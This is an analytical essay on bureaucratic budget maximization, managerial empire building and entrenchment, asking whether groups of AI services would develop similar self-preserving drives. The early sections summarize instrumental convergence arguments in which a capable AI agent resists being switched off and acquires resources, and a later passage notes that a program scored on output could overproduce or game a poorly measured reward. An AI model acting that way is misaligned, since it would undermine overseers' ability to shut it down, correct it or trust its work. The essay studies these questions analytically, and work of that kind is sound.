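# Self-preservation and budget growth in organizations, and whether groups of AI services would show them

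## The question and the ideas it rests on

Government bureaus, companies and associations divide their work into small jobs. In a tax office, one clerk checks returns, another answers letters, and hardly anyone decides what the office as a whole should do. Yet these organizations regularly lobby legislators, ask for larger budgets than the year before, and fight proposals to merge or abolish them. Economists, political scientists and sociologists have offered competing explanations for this behavior since at least the mid-twentieth century.

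The question also matters for artificial intelligence. Some researchers expect advanced AI to take the form of many limited programs, each doing a task such as translating a text, testing code or booking a shipment for a person or another program. If people with narrow jobs can together form an organization that protects itself and grows, perhaps narrow programs can too. Whether they would depends on why organizations do it.

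A *bounded member* is a person or program that does one limited job inside a larger organization and does not direct the whole. The *aggregate* is the organization or system as a whole. An *AI service* is an AI system that performs a task of limited scope and duration for a user or another system. An *instrumental drive* is a tendency to seek survival, resources or influence because they help with some other goal. An organization has no mind, so saying that it seeks something only describes the direction in which its members' actions tend. For example, a trade association seeks money in the sense that its director writes to ministers and its board votes for a higher subscription.

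### From organizations to AI services

The inference at issue runs like this:

1. Each member of a bureau, firm or association is bounded.
2. The aggregate nevertheless seeks to survive and to obtain more resources.
3. So the narrowness of the members' jobs does not keep instrumental drives out of the aggregate.
4. A large system of AI services is also an aggregate of bounded members.
5. So it too would seek survival and resources.

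Steps 1 to 3 provide good support for the modest conclusion that narrow parts can make up a self-protecting whole, since one real case is enough to show it. Step 5 is a stronger claim, which follows only if whatever produces the drives in human organizations is also present in a system of programs. The first four steps don't identify that cause.

The most obvious possible difference is in the members. A clerk's job is narrow, but the clerk is a whole person with a pension, a rank, a mortgage and perhaps hopes of promotion. These are *personal stakes*, meaning what a member could gain or lose if the organization grows or closes. People also plan decades ahead, and those plans affect how they act at work. Step 1 is therefore true of the jobs but not of the people who hold them. A program that translates one French sentence into English has no salary to lose. If personal stakes account for all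 of the resistance that organizations put up, the clerk and the program are not alike in the respect that matters, and the inference from step 4 to step 5 fails.

Step 2 is also open to some doubt. Organizations close every year, some without much resistance, and a tendency that only some organizations show is a weaker basis for extrapolation.

### Instrumental convergence

In a March 2008 lecture, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of an argument for expecting self-preservation even where nobody has a personal stake. The published transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), considers a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play once it is switched off, so actions that allow this score very badly by its own standard, and a sufficiently capable robot would act to prevent it. It would also try to acquire space, time, energy and matter, since having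 more of them helps with almost any goal. The paper behind the lecture, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), uses "drives" for tendencies that will be present in such systems unless designers explicitly counteract them.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) turned this into a general thesis called *instrumental convergence*. Some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples are survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. An agent whose goal extends some way into the future has a reason to survive, even if it places no value on its own existence, because it can then act later to make success more likely.

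Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge like hunger. He points out that most adults fill in a tax return, yet nobody says they have a drive to do so. They do it because trouble with the tax authorities would interfere with nearly everything else they want. The comparison suits organizations rather well, since a charity's annual appeal for funds looks much more like a means to its other goals than the result of an urge to raise money.

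The thesis has three conditions, which matter more for organizations than for the imagined superintelligence that Bostrom mainly has in mind. First, the goal must concern the future. Second, the means must be worth using. Bostrom allows that acquiring resources may not be worthwhile for agents that lack easy ways to do it, or that compete with others of similar power. Third, there must be an agent that picks its actions by their effect on a goal. An organization meets this last condition only roughly. Omohundro remarks that in collective agents with many components, conflict between locally rational parts often makes the whole irrational. Two departments fighting over one budget line are a familiar example. A group can therefore be worse than its members at pursuing any single aim, including survival.

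### A worked example

A calculation shows the effect of how far ahead a goal extends. In this example, a public laboratory tests drinking water, and a normal period's work counts as 1 unit. After each period, there is a 10% chance that the government closes the laboratory. The director can divert 5% of output into lobbying, which cuts the chance to 2%. The director cares only about the number of tests and would earn the same salary elsewhere if the laboratory closed.

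If output per period is *q* and the chance of surviving from one period to the next is *s*, expected output over *T* periods is *q*(1 + *s* + *s*² + … + *s*^(*T*−1)). Lobbying lowers *q* from 1 to 0.95 and raises *s* from 0.9 to 0.98.

| Periods the goal covers | Expected output, never lobbying | Expected output, lobbying every period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 2.79 |
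| 20 | 8.8 | 15.8 |
| No limit | 10 | 47.5 |

A director whose goal covers one period gets more work done by not lobbying politicians. Over three periods, lobbying gets slightly more done, and over twenty it nearly doubles the work. Nobody in the example is selfish or values the laboratory for its own sake, so whether to lobby depends on the length of the goal.

Lobbying in one period reduces output by 0.05 units and raises the chance of survival by 8 percentage points, so it is worthwhile when the output still to come exceeds 0.625 units (0.05 ÷ 0.08). A laboratory with a fixed end date should therefore lobby in every period except the last. Over two periods, this policy yields 1.93 units, more than either column of the table.

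Budget growth works the same way. Suppose a grant application uses 0.05 units once and adds 0.02 units to every later period. Applying is worthwhile if the laboratory can expect to survive for more than two and a half later periods. A lower risk of closure makes growth worthwhile for slightly shorter goals. The goal has to cover at least five periods if the risk is 10% per period, and at least four if it is 2%.

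This result depends heavily on the assumption that closure destroys the output. Suppose an equally good laboratory takes over whenever this one closes. The public then gets 20 units over twenty periods if nobody lobbies, and about 19.2 if the first laboratory lobbies for as long as it lasts. A director who wants the water tested, no matter by whom, should then accept closure, and only one who wants this laboratory to do the testing should still lobby. Real officials seldom have to say which they want, and they usually have some reason to think that a successor would be worse.

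How much an agent gives up by lobbying also matters. Bostrom notes that even an agent with a tiny goal, such as making 32 paperclips, might acquire resources without end if it gave up nothing by doing so, because it could always use them to check the paperclips once more. A short goal therefore protects against instrumental drives only when the agent has to give something up to act on them.

Expected output is only one possible measure of success. Nathaniel Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. This matters in the laboratory example. If the director wants to maximize the chance that the laboratory delivers at least one full unit, lobbying in the first period can only hurt, because a laboratory that does not lobby is certain to deliver the unit in that period.

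### Comprehensive AI services

The programs in step 4 come from a model of AI development that the engineer K. Eric Drexler calls *comprehensive AI services*. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) treats AI systems as services that perform tasks for users, whereas earlier writing on superintelligence mostly imagined a single artificial mind with its own goals. Drexler imagines the range of tasks widening until it covers nearly everything people want done. The services are "comprehensive" because they include developing new services. General intelligence is a property of the whole collection, and an AI agent is one more product that the collection can supply. Drexler's usual example of a service is Google's translation system, which has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, however much information about the world it contains. Four years later, in *“Reframing Superintelligence”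 + LLMs + 4 years*, he judged that the abstract model fitted reality quite well, although systems built on large language models were very different from anything he had expected.

Drexler accepts instrumental convergence for goals of indefinite scope and duration, but he denies that practical services need such goals. This is the core of his case that services need not acquire drives. In the terms of the laboratory example, he puts services in the top row of the table, but not organizations. He writes that societies and organizations "may be drawn toward convergent instrumental goals". A large system of services is hard to group with either individual services or organizations, because each task inside it ends quickly while the system may run for decades.

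Other writers count existing organizations as superintelligent already. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, told a Harvard audience that corporations, democracies and religions all have abilities that individual people lack, and that superintelligence in this sense has existed for thousands of years, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*. AISafety.info's introductory article *Are corporations superintelligent* accepts the label only in a limited sense. Corporations come closest to what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence, but he reserves that term for hypothetical systems far more powerful than any present human group.

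Calling corporations superintelligent tells us little about their drives, because the label describes what they can do. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Weyl thinks of superintelligence as a collective system that regulates itself, which is something like self-maintenance, but he regards this as healthy. He worries about digital systems cut off from people, which lack the feedback to keep themselves in balance.

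### Four explanations and a test

There are four competing explanations for the behavior in step 2. On the self-interest account, members defend and enlarge the organization because their pay, posts and careers depend on how well it does. The best-known version is the economist William Niskanen's model, in which officials seek the largest possible budget. On the mission account, members believe in the work and want survival and money as means to it, as the laboratory's director does. On the third account, which is based on selection and outside pressure, organizations that happen to protect themselves outlast the rest, and those that depend on outside funding must keep their funders satisfied, whatever anyone inside intends. Finally, users may have arranged their own affairs around what the organization supplies, so that replacing it would be a greater burden than keeping it.

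The best way to tell these accounts apart is to ask how much of the lobbying, budget requests and resistance would remain if no member stood to gain from the organization's growth or lose from its closure.

If self-interest fully explains the behavior, removing it would leave none. Under the mission account, the behavior would remain, provided that the goal extends into the future and closure would set it back. Selection would also continue, because it needs only differences between organizations and unequal rates of survival. The effect of dependence would hardly change, since the people who resist closure in that case are mostly outside the organization. This matters for AI because replacing staff with AI services is, at least on the face of it, a way to carry out this test. Step 5 depends on how much of the behavior the last three explanations can account for.

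The essay *Ascended Economy* imagines an economy that keeps expanding after people have dropped out of it, like a strategy game in which the player mines resources to build weapons to conquer territory with more resources to mine. The essay is weak evidence that this would happen, because it assumes the expansion that needs explaining. A more realistic case is the company with no employees. Davis (2026), in *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees*, warns of "algorithmic corporations" in which automated systems replace people and put shareholder value first. The shareholders would still be people with a personal stake in the company, though, since they would lose money if it closed. If such a company resisted closure, that would be weak evidence that AI services had caused the resistance.

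Self-interest and mission are easier to tell apart when the mission ends. Bostrom's agent treats survival as a means to its final goal, and it has reason to keep that goal fixed, because a changed goal would no longer serve the present one. Members who care only about the mission can therefore be expected to let the organization close once the work is finished or another body can do it better, while members protecting their jobs can be expected to look for a new mission.

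## The budget-maximizing official

The director in the laboratory example earned the same salary whether or not the laboratory survived. The self-interest account starts from the fact that most real officials have more at stake. In the 1950s and 1960s, several economists began to assume that voters, politicians and civil servants mostly look after their own interests, as they already assumed of shoppers and firms. Economists call this approach *public choice*.

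Two early books applied it to bureaucracy without much mathematics. Gordon Tullock's *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965) describes officials who seek promotion by pleasing whoever can promote them, whether or not the public benefits. Anthony Downs, in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), argued that growth suits nearly everyone in a bureau. Ambitious staff get new posts to rise into, and a director can settle a quarrel between two departments by giving both more.

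William Niskanen put the idea into algebra. In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), he complained that economics had no theory of what bureaucrats maximize. He proposed that they maximize their bureau's total budget, and developed this theory at length in a 1971 book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*. An official who does this is a *budget maximizer*.

### Why a larger budget is worth having

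Niskanen lists seven things that an official may want: salary, perquisites of the office, public reputation, power, patronage (jobs and favors to hand out), ease of managing the bureau and ease of making changes. He contends that all seven rise with the total budget. This is plausible for salary and patronage, since the head of an office of 2,000 people usually holds a higher rank than the head of an office of 20 and has more posts to fill. It is less clear why a bigger office would be easier to run, and Niskanen drops the claim for ease of management and ease of making changes in the 1971 book.

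The article offers little evidence for the link. It reports that the most distinguished public servants of recent years had substantially increased their bureaus' budgets, but the same pattern would appear if legislators gave more money to officials who were already doing well.

The theory doesn't require greedy officials. Niskanen thought the budget was an adequate stand-in for what officials want, even if they care little about money and a great deal about making changes in the public interest, because those changes cost money. This makes the assumption more plausible but the theory less purely about self-interest. The algebra below works for any official who wants a larger budget, and would work equally well for the laboratory director.

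### How the bureau gets the money

Officials who want a large budget still need a legislature to grant it. Niskanen argues that a legislature would do so because a bureau offers a whole year's work in return for a whole year's budget, unlike a shop, which charges a price per item and lets customers decide how many to buy.

Suppose a shopper would pay up to $10 for a first loaf of bread, $6 for a second and $2 for a third. At $6 a loaf, the shopper buys two for $12 and is $4 better off, since the two loaves were worth $16. If the only baker in town instead offers three loaves for $18 or none at all, the shopper has no reason to refuse but gains nothing. Economists call the shopper's $4 gain in the first case *consumer surplus*. An all-or-nothing offer lets the seller take all of it. Niskanen credits the idea to Tullock.

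The offer works only if the bureau is the sole supplier and knows more about costs than the legislature does, because otherwise the legislature could ask for a smaller quantity. The economist David Friedman, in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, explains how the bureau uses this knowledge. It finds the largest output it can produce for just under what that output is worth to the legislature, then exaggerates the cost of every smaller output so that asking for less looks like a bad bargain.

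### The model

Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, give the simplest form of the algebra. Let *Q* be the quantity of a service, such as the number of bridges a bureau inspects. The legislature values *Q* units at *aQ* − *bQ*², so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. The minimum cost of producing them is *cQ* + *dQ*², so each extra unit costs more.

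An extra unit is worth about *a* − 2*bQ* and costs about *c* + 2*dQ*. Production should continue until the two are equal, which gives the best output:

*Q* = (*a* − *c*) / 2(*b* + *d*)

The all-or-nothing offer gives the bureau a budget equal to the full value of its output, *aQ* − *bQ*². The official therefore chooses the *Q* at which this value is highest. Two things can stop the expansion:

- The value of the output peaks at *Q* = *a*/2*b*. Beyond that point, extra units are worth less than nothing to the legislature, and the budget would fall.
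- The budget must cover the cost, so *aQ* − *bQ*² has to be at least *cQ* + *dQ*². This holds as long as *Q* is no more than (*a* − *c*)/(*b* + *d*), which is exactly twice the best output.

The bureau stops at whichever limit it reaches first. Take *a* = 100, *b* = 1, *c* = 40 and *d* = 0.5.

| Output | Value to the legislature | Least cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 900 | 450 | 450 |
| 20 | 1,600 | 1,000 | 600 |
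| 30 | 2,100 | 1,650 | 450 |
| 40 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |

The best output is 20 units, where the value to the public exceeds the cost by 600. A budget maximizer considers only the value column, because that is the budget, and expands output to 40. The budget would be largest at 50, but beyond 40 it would not cover the cost. The fortieth unit is worth about 20 and costs about 80, and the losses on units 21 to 40 cancel the 600 gained on the first 20.

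This bureau produces the promised output at the lowest possible cost, so an auditor would find nothing wrong. The loss comes entirely from producing too much.

If the work is cheaper, with *c* = 10, the best output is 30, and the bureau could cover its costs up to an output of 60. It stops at 50 because its budget peaks there, at 2,500. The necessary cost is only 1,750, so the other 750 is waste. An auditor could find waste in this case, but Niskanen warns analysts to expect no help from the bureau, which has no incentive to work out its minimum costs or to reveal them. He expected new bureaus to watch their costs closely, because their budgets barely cover them, but he did not expect older bureaus, or any that faced a rapid rise in demand, to care about theirs.

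The article also gives a numerical example comparing a bureau with other ways of supplying the same service. A competitive industry produces 100 units, a private monopoly 50 and a bureau about 167. Consumers gain 5,000 from the competitive industry, 1,250 from the monopoly and nothing from the bureau. Suppliers of specialized labor and materials gain about 3,470 from the bureau, compared with 1,250 under competition.

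This pattern of gains connects the model to resistance to closure. The model has no time dimension, so it cannot show a bureau defending itself over the years. But a closed bureau has no budget, so a budget maximizer would oppose closing it. Consumers like those in the example, who are no better off with the bureau, have little reason to defend it. Niskanen therefore expected the main interest in continuing a bureau "(or a war)" to come from the bureau itself and its specialized suppliers. He also expected officials to spend much of their time on promotion, for instance by describing their output as a public "need" or a military "requirement" that must be met whatever it costs.

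### Officials who want something other than size

In 1974 the economists Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger argued that managers care about the *discretionary budget*, the money left over after the bureau has produced its promised output at the lowest possible cost. Officials can't keep this money for themselves, but they can spend it on extra staff, better offices, travel or their own projects.

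In the example with *c* = 40, an official who cares only about the discretionary budget would choose an output of 20, where the gap between value and cost is widest. The bureau would ask for 1,600, spend 1,000 on the work and keep 600 as slack to use as it liked. The legislature would get the right amount of service but overpay by 60%. An official who cares about both size and slack would choose an output between 20 and 40. At 30 units, the budget is 2,100 and the slack is 450.

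Niskanen later came to accept this view. Miller and Moe note that a 1975 article of his already gave officials a more complicated set of wants. *The Budget-maximizing bureaucrat* (Blais and Dion, 1991) collected appraisals of the theory twenty years after his book. In his own chapter, Niskanen gave up the assumption that officials maximize the total budget and said instead that they maximize the discretionary part.

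Patrick Dunleavy, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, accepted that officials are self-interested but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He pointed out that a bigger budget benefits everybody in the bureau, including those who did nothing to get it. Suppose a larger budget would be worth $2,000 to an official, and a month of evenings spent preparing the case for it would raise the chance of success by two percentage points. The official can expect to gain $40 from that work and would do better to spend the time applying for a better post.

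Dunleavy also distinguished the money a bureau spends on its own staff and running costs from the money it passes on to others. If a pensions ministry raises pensions by 5%, its total budget grows by a large sum, but its staff are no better off.

Dunleavy argued that senior officials, who have the most influence over a bureau's policy, would rather do interesting work in a small, elite unit close to ministers than run a huge organization, which brings more staff, more risk and more trouble. They therefore reshape the bureau to suit themselves by handing routine work to separate agencies or contractors, which he called *bureau-shaping*. This theory fits the British "Next Steps" reforms, which began in 1988 and moved much of the government's executive work out of the central departments. Officials who wanted to maximize their budgets should have fought those reforms bitterly. Bureau-shaping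 also gives officials a selfish reason to accept a smaller budget, though some agency heads have refused larger budgets for the sake of their agency's mission.

### Legislatures that bargain back

The legislature in Niskanen's model tells the bureau the most it would pay for every possible quantity, then lets the official choose. Miller and Moe compare this to handing over one's utility function, which no sensible buyer would do. Niskanen's book attributes the legislature's behavior to its committees. Legislators who especially want a service tend to sit on the committee that oversees it, and the committee then offers the full legislature a single budget to accept or reject. Miller and Moe reply that most studies of American appropriations committees describe them as frugal, and that if committees do cause the problem, the legislature deserves most of the blame.

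They therefore built a model in which the committee makes the final decision. The committee follows a rule of thumb and pays a flat price for each unit, because it cannot know the bureau's true costs. The outcome depends on which side has to speak first.

If the committee first announces how much it would buy at each price, the official can work out which price brings in the most money. With *c* = 40, the official gets the largest budget that still covers the costs by quoting 52 per unit. The committee then buys 24 units for 1,248. That is slightly too many units, but the public still keeps 576 of the possible 600.

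If the bureau must state its costs before it knows what the committee wants, the official does best by telling the truth. At any given price, the bureau gets the largest budget by offering as much output as it can produce at that price. Its offers therefore reveal its true average costs, and the committee uses them to choose the best output.

| Arrangement, with *c* = 40 | Output | Budget | Least cost | Legislature's net gain |
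|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing offer, official wants the largest budget | 40 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |
| All-or-nothing offer, official wants the largest discretionary budget | 20 | 1,600 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Flat price, committee speaks first, official wants the largest budget | 24 | 1,248 | 1,248 | 576 |
| Flat price, bureau speaks first, official wants the largest budget | 20 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 |

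The official wants the same thing in the first, third and fourth rows. The change in bargaining rules alone lowers the budget from 2,400 to 1,000.

When the work costs less, a budget maximizer can even leave the government too small. If *c* = 10 and the committee speaks first, the official quotes a price of 50, more than twice the true unit cost of 22.5, because that price brings in the most money. The committee then buys 25 units, but the best number is 30.

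These results depend on the committee hiding what it would be willing to pay and sticking to its rule of thumb. A member who wants more of the service may leak the information. If the committee gives up the flat price as well, the bureau can match its stated costs to the committee's valuation, and Niskanen's outcome returns for a committee that represents the whole legislature. Miller and Moe were suspicious of budget reforms that make politicians spell out their aims in detail, since the bureau can then learn how much to ask for. They did not claim to know how real committees usually behave, and they called for research to find out.

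### Whether growth pays

Economists have written far more theory on this subject than tests of it. Dollery and Hamburger (1995) remark in *The Dunleavy and Niskanen Models of Bureaucracy* that researchers had made comparatively little effort to test the theories.

Some of the tests look at the size of government. In *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes*, a chapter in the Blais and Dion volume, the political scientist D. Roderick Kiewiet (1991) discusses Thomas Borcherding's 1977 attempt to explain public spending by changes in income, wealth and population. Kiewiet reports that Borcherding attributed only about half of the growth to rising public demand. Budget maximizers could explain some of the other half, but so could generous committees, lobbying by contractors and anything else the calculation omitted, which makes the figure poor evidence for any one of them.

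Price changes provide a sharper test of Niskanen's model. A bureau whose unit costs fall should expand so much that its total budget rises, unless the budget is already at its peak. If *c* drops from 40 to 34 in the example, output rises from 40 to 44 and the budget from 2,400 to 2,464. Demand for public services should therefore look elastic, but the estimates available by 1981 did not support this.

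Most of the direct evidence concerns pay. If officials promote growth for the sake of their salaries, salaries should rise faster in growing bureaus. Robert Young reviewed this question in the Blais and Dion volume and found a weak connection between budget growth and officials' careers. In the most detailed study, *Agency Growth, Salaries and the Protected Bureaucrat* (1989), the economists Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap used a random sample of individual white-collar US federal employees and found no significant positive relationship between an agency's growth and its employees' salaries.

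In their later book, *Explaining the Success of Federal Employees as an Interest Group*, Johnson and Libecap (1994) describe a sample of 15,000 employees in 1980 and in 1985, across 45 agencies. They estimated the change in earnings in each agency, allowing for differences between employees, and compared it with the growth in the agency's staff. Only one of their many tests showed a significant positive effect. In that test, doubling an agency's size raised salaries by only 4.4% relative to an agency that did not grow. Without the Department of Defense, the effect was no longer significant.

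The civil service rules explain why. Congress usually raises pay by the same percentage across the General Schedule, the national pay scale for white-collar staff. Promotion depends heavily on seniority, and agencies hire outsiders at many levels, so new senior posts do not all go to existing staff. Johnson and Libecap also compared the annual pay rises that Congress granted between 1949 and 1990 with the growth of the General Schedule workforce and found no significant link. Over the same period, state and local workforces grew by 292% and the federal workforce by 63%, yet federal employees kept a pay advantage of 22% to 39%.

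These findings undermine the broader claim, common in public choice, that ordinary employees push for growth because it raises their pay. They do not directly refute Niskanen, because his model is about the person who runs the bureau, and most people in the sample did not run one. Salary is also only one of the motives he lists, and salary figures cannot measure power or reputation.

Downs argued in 1957 that government employees have an especially strong reason to vote because their incomes depend on the result. In the 1984 elections, 77% of federal employees reported voting, against 65% of private-sector employees. After adjusting for education, age, earnings and similar differences, Johnson and Libecap found a gap of only 1.6 percentage points in 1984 and −1.1 in 1986, neither statistically significant. But state and local employees' turnout was 4 to 9 points higher than that of comparable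 private-sector workers.

Federal employees looked after themselves in other ways. Their unions lobbied over pay and civil service rules, and the letter carriers' political fund alone gave about $1.7 million to federal candidates in the 1987–88 election cycle. In the House, a disproportionate share of the unions' money went to members of the committee that dealt with the civil service. Supervisors also moved existing jobs into higher grades, and Johnson and Libecap estimate that this raised a typical salary about 3% above what Congress had authorized. Neither method requires an agency to grow, and little of the employees' political activity concerned the size of any particular agency.

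### What senior officials say they want

The people Niskanen had in mind are closer to the Senior Executive Service, which is mostly the US government's top career officials. In *The budget-minimizing bureaucrat?* (2002), Julie Dolan, a political scientist at Macalester College, contrasted Niskanen's theory with *representative bureaucracy*, the idea that officials who resemble the public will tend to want what the public wants. Dolan used surveys and interviews from 1996 and 1997 to compare senior executives' spending preferences with the general public's on 15 government programs.

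The executives were more frugal than the public. Government Executive (2002), a magazine for federal managers, reported that 47% of the public wanted more spending on Social Security, compared with fewer than 10% of the executives. The executives preferred more spending on only two of the 15 programs, the environment and foreign aid.

Officials can favor less spending in general and still want more for their own departments, so the most useful result concerns their own programs. Career officials at the Department of Health and Human Services wanted less spending than the public did on health care, child care and AIDS research, all of which their department handled. They thought public schools, which the department did not run, deserved extra money more than those programs did. Dolan argued that self-serving budget maximizers would have shown a larger gap between their views of their own programs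 and their views of other programs.

She had reservations about the comparison with the public, because people who answer surveys often ask for more of everything and the executives knew much more about what the government already spent. The answers were also anonymous, so the executives did not have to act on them. An official might think that health spending is high enough and still defend every line of the department's request at a budget hearing, because that is part of the job. The survey is therefore good evidence that executives do not privately want larger budgets, but weaker evidence about what their agencies ask for.

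Newer tests are hard to find. Fifty years after the 1971 book, Cornejo Rallo (2021), in *Controlando al “burócrata maximizador del presupuesto”*, examined how much of the theory still holds by looking at the controls governments now place on budgets. This is closer to Miller and Moe's concern with those who grant the budget than to a new measurement of what officials want.

### Members without pay or careers

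In its narrow form, the self-interest account predicts that a bureau staffed entirely by AI services would have no internal reason to ask for more money than its work requires. Any remaining pressure to grow would come from people, such as the bureau's contractors or the firm that owns the software.

The evidence on pay makes this prediction less reassuring. Johnson and Libecap found that most federal employees gained almost nothing from their agencies' growth. To the extent that those agencies sought larger budgets anyway, pay can't have been the main reason, so removing the pay motive by replacing employees with programs would leave the main reason in place. A defender of Niskanen can answer that budget growth is driven by top officials' desire for power and reputation. Programs would lack those motives too, but the tests of pay do not show how much of the behavior those motives explain.

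The other half of Niskanen's argument, which does not depend on motives, is that a legislature overpays because it has one supplier and only that supplier knows the costs. A hospital that buys all its scheduling from a single AI system, and cannot independently judge how much computing the work needs, is in much the same position. If the seller earns more when the system uses more computing, the seller can play the role of the budget-maximizing official. Miller and Moe observe that private managers who maximize sales revenue behave exactly like budget maximizers in the same kind of market. Several interchangeable suppliers would weaken the seller's bargaining position, which is why Niskanen recommended competition between bureaus.

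A program with no personal stake in the result could also end up in the official's role because of how its designers score it. Suppose they reward it for the number of units it produces and require only that the budget cover the cost. In the example with *c* = 10, it would produce 60 units, which is worse than the 50 that Niskanen's official would choose, because the last ten units have negative value. If the designers scored it on value minus cost instead, it would stop at 30.

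This remedy resembles one that Niskanen proposed for people, which was to cut the salaries of the top 5% of a bureau's staff as its budget rises for a given set of outputs. Designers can change a program's score much more easily than a government can change its pay scales. Niskanen's caveat applies to both schemes, which work only if someone can measure the output accurately. Otherwise, the easiest way to earn the reward is to do less of the work.

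## Managers who build empires and leaders who keep their posts

Niskanen's official deals with a legislature that cannot buy the bureau's services elsewhere. Company managers answer to shareholders, who can sell their shares, vote out the board or accept a bid from a rival. Members of a union or political party can vote out their leaders. If self-interest explains why firms and associations protect themselves and grow, it must work despite these checks.

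### Owners and managers

A large company may have a hundred thousand shareholders, few of whom own enough to make reading its accounts worth their time. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means argued that such scattered ownership leaves control with managers who own very little of the business. The pattern persisted, and in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003), Bertrand and Mullainathan cite a representative sample of large US public firms in which 90% of chief executives owned less than 5% of their company.

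Economists call it *empire building* when managers expand a firm for their own benefit at the owners' expense. William Baumol, Robin Marris and Oliver Williamson built theories of the firm on this idea between 1959 and 1964. *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986), by the financial economist Michael Jensen, argues that owners should expect empire building when a firm has *free cash flow*, the money left after it has paid for every project that earns more than shareholders could earn elsewhere at similar risk. By definition, the firm has no good use for this money, so it should go to the shareholders. Managers would rather keep it, because a larger firm brings them much the same rewards as a larger budget brings Niskanen's official.

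Suppose a firm has $100 million to spare, and its shareholders could earn 10% elsewhere. The chief executive spends the money on a new division that earns 5%, or $5 million a year. That income is worth only $50 million to the shareholders, so they lose the other $50 million. A chief executive who owns 1% of the shares loses $500,000, which a few years of higher pay for running a bigger company could easily make up.

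Jensen's main example was the American oil industry after 1973. High prices brought in a lot of cash while demand for oil was falling. Companies kept drilling, and some bought unrelated businesses. Mobil bought the owner of the Montgomery Ward department stores, and Exxon bought a manufacturer of electrical equipment. Jensen thought debt was a good remedy, because a manager can cut a dividend with little more than embarrassment but can't skip an interest payment without risking bankruptcy. The threat of a takeover also helps, since a buyer can acquire a badly run firm cheaply, replace its managers and stop the waste.

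### Investments that only one manager can run

Managers can also protect themselves by choosing investments that make them hard to replace, as Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny modeled in *Management Entrenchment* (1989). Managers are *entrenched* when they have made it costly for the owners to dismiss them.

A haulage company might have to choose between two projects that cost the same. A standard warehouse would be worth $100 million under any competent manager. A delivery network that relies on the current manager's contacts would be worth $95 million under that manager and $80 million under the best available successor. The warehouse is better for the owners. But once the company has built the network, the manager can demand up to $15 million in extra pay and perks before the owners would do better with someone else. In the worst case, the owners get $80 million instead of $100 million.

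The manager in this example doesn't need the firm to grow. The warehouse and the network cost the same, but only one of them secures the manager's job. An organization can therefore become harder to reform without getting larger.

### What eleven firms did with a windfall

Jensen's argument is hard to test because firms with plenty of cash usually have good prospects too, and a manager who invests in good prospects is doing the right thing. In an ideal test, firms would receive a large sum while their prospects stayed the same.

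Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1994), in *What do firms do with cash windfalls?*, came close to this by studying lawsuits. They searched newspaper indexes for 1980 to 1986 and found 110 companies that had won or lost awards. They dropped cases in which the verdict might affect the firm's future business, small awards, firms with incomplete records and firms that had lost, which left 11 winners. The telephone equipment maker DASA, for example, won about $8 million after tax and legal fees, more than six times its annual sales, because of AT&T's past treatment of products that DASA no longer made.

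The median award was 22% of the firm's assets. Most of these firms had little reason to invest the money, so their owners would normally have wanted it back. Investors valued the median firm at only 52% of the book value of its assets, which suggests that they expected it to earn poor returns.

| What the firms did after the award | Median, as a share of the award |
|---|---|
| Extra investment in plant and equipment | 6% |
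| Purchases of other businesses | 101% |
| Extra dividends | 0% |
| Buying back the firm's own shares | 29% |
| Extra cash pay for the top three executives | 16% |
| Additional long-term debt | 15% |

The rows can't be added because each gives the median for a separate decision and the firms also had other sources of money. Still, most of the firms borrowed more after a windfall that could have paid off some of their debts.

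The more troubled firms bought their way into new lines of business. DASA bought oil wells and a debt collection business. UNC Resources, which had mined uranium, began training pilots and repairing turbines. Many of these ventures failed, and DASA sold two of its three new businesses within two years.

Even the money that did go to shareholders often strengthened the managers' position. Most firms bought back shares from large outside shareholders, who might have challenged the management, instead of making an offer to all shareholders. Howell, an auto parts maker, bought out part of the founder's family and the 25% stake held by the company it had sued. The chief executive, the founder's son, meanwhile raised his own holding from 30% to 53%. Howell was also one of only two firms to pay out a large part of the award in dividends, and at both firms the managers and their families owned a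 lot of the shares.

Blanchard and colleagues conclude that managers want the firm to survive and stay independent, with themselves in charge. This fits the evidence better than greed for size, because many of the firms closed parts of their old business while buying new ones. But the researchers admit that 11 firms are too few to settle the matter, and most of these firms were in poor shape. Jamesbury, an equipment maker, looks like an exception, since it used its award to build a plant for new products and its shares gained more in total value than the award was worth.

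The purchases probably did not pay off. The researchers compared each firm's value after three years with what it would have been if the firm had instead earned 10% on the money it spent on research, equipment and acquisitions. By their most direct measure, the median firm was $31 million worse off. The median loss was about $20 million by another measure and almost nothing by the third.

The researchers doubt that the extra pay was a fair reward for winning the case, because winning lawsuits is the lawyers' work. The legal scholars Bebchuk and Fried cite this study to support their view that executive pay is partly a result of the conflict between managers and owners, even though boards present it as the solution.

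The three firms in the study that bought no other businesses all merged within three years, which the researchers did not expect. Holding a lot of cash makes a firm attractive to buyers, so even a manager who would rather save the money may have to spend it to keep the firm independent. If this is right, some of the waste came from outside pressure, and a less selfish manager might have behaved in much the same way.

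### What managers did when takeovers became harder

Lawsuits gave managers more money. A series of state laws gave them more security, which allows a different test of what they want.

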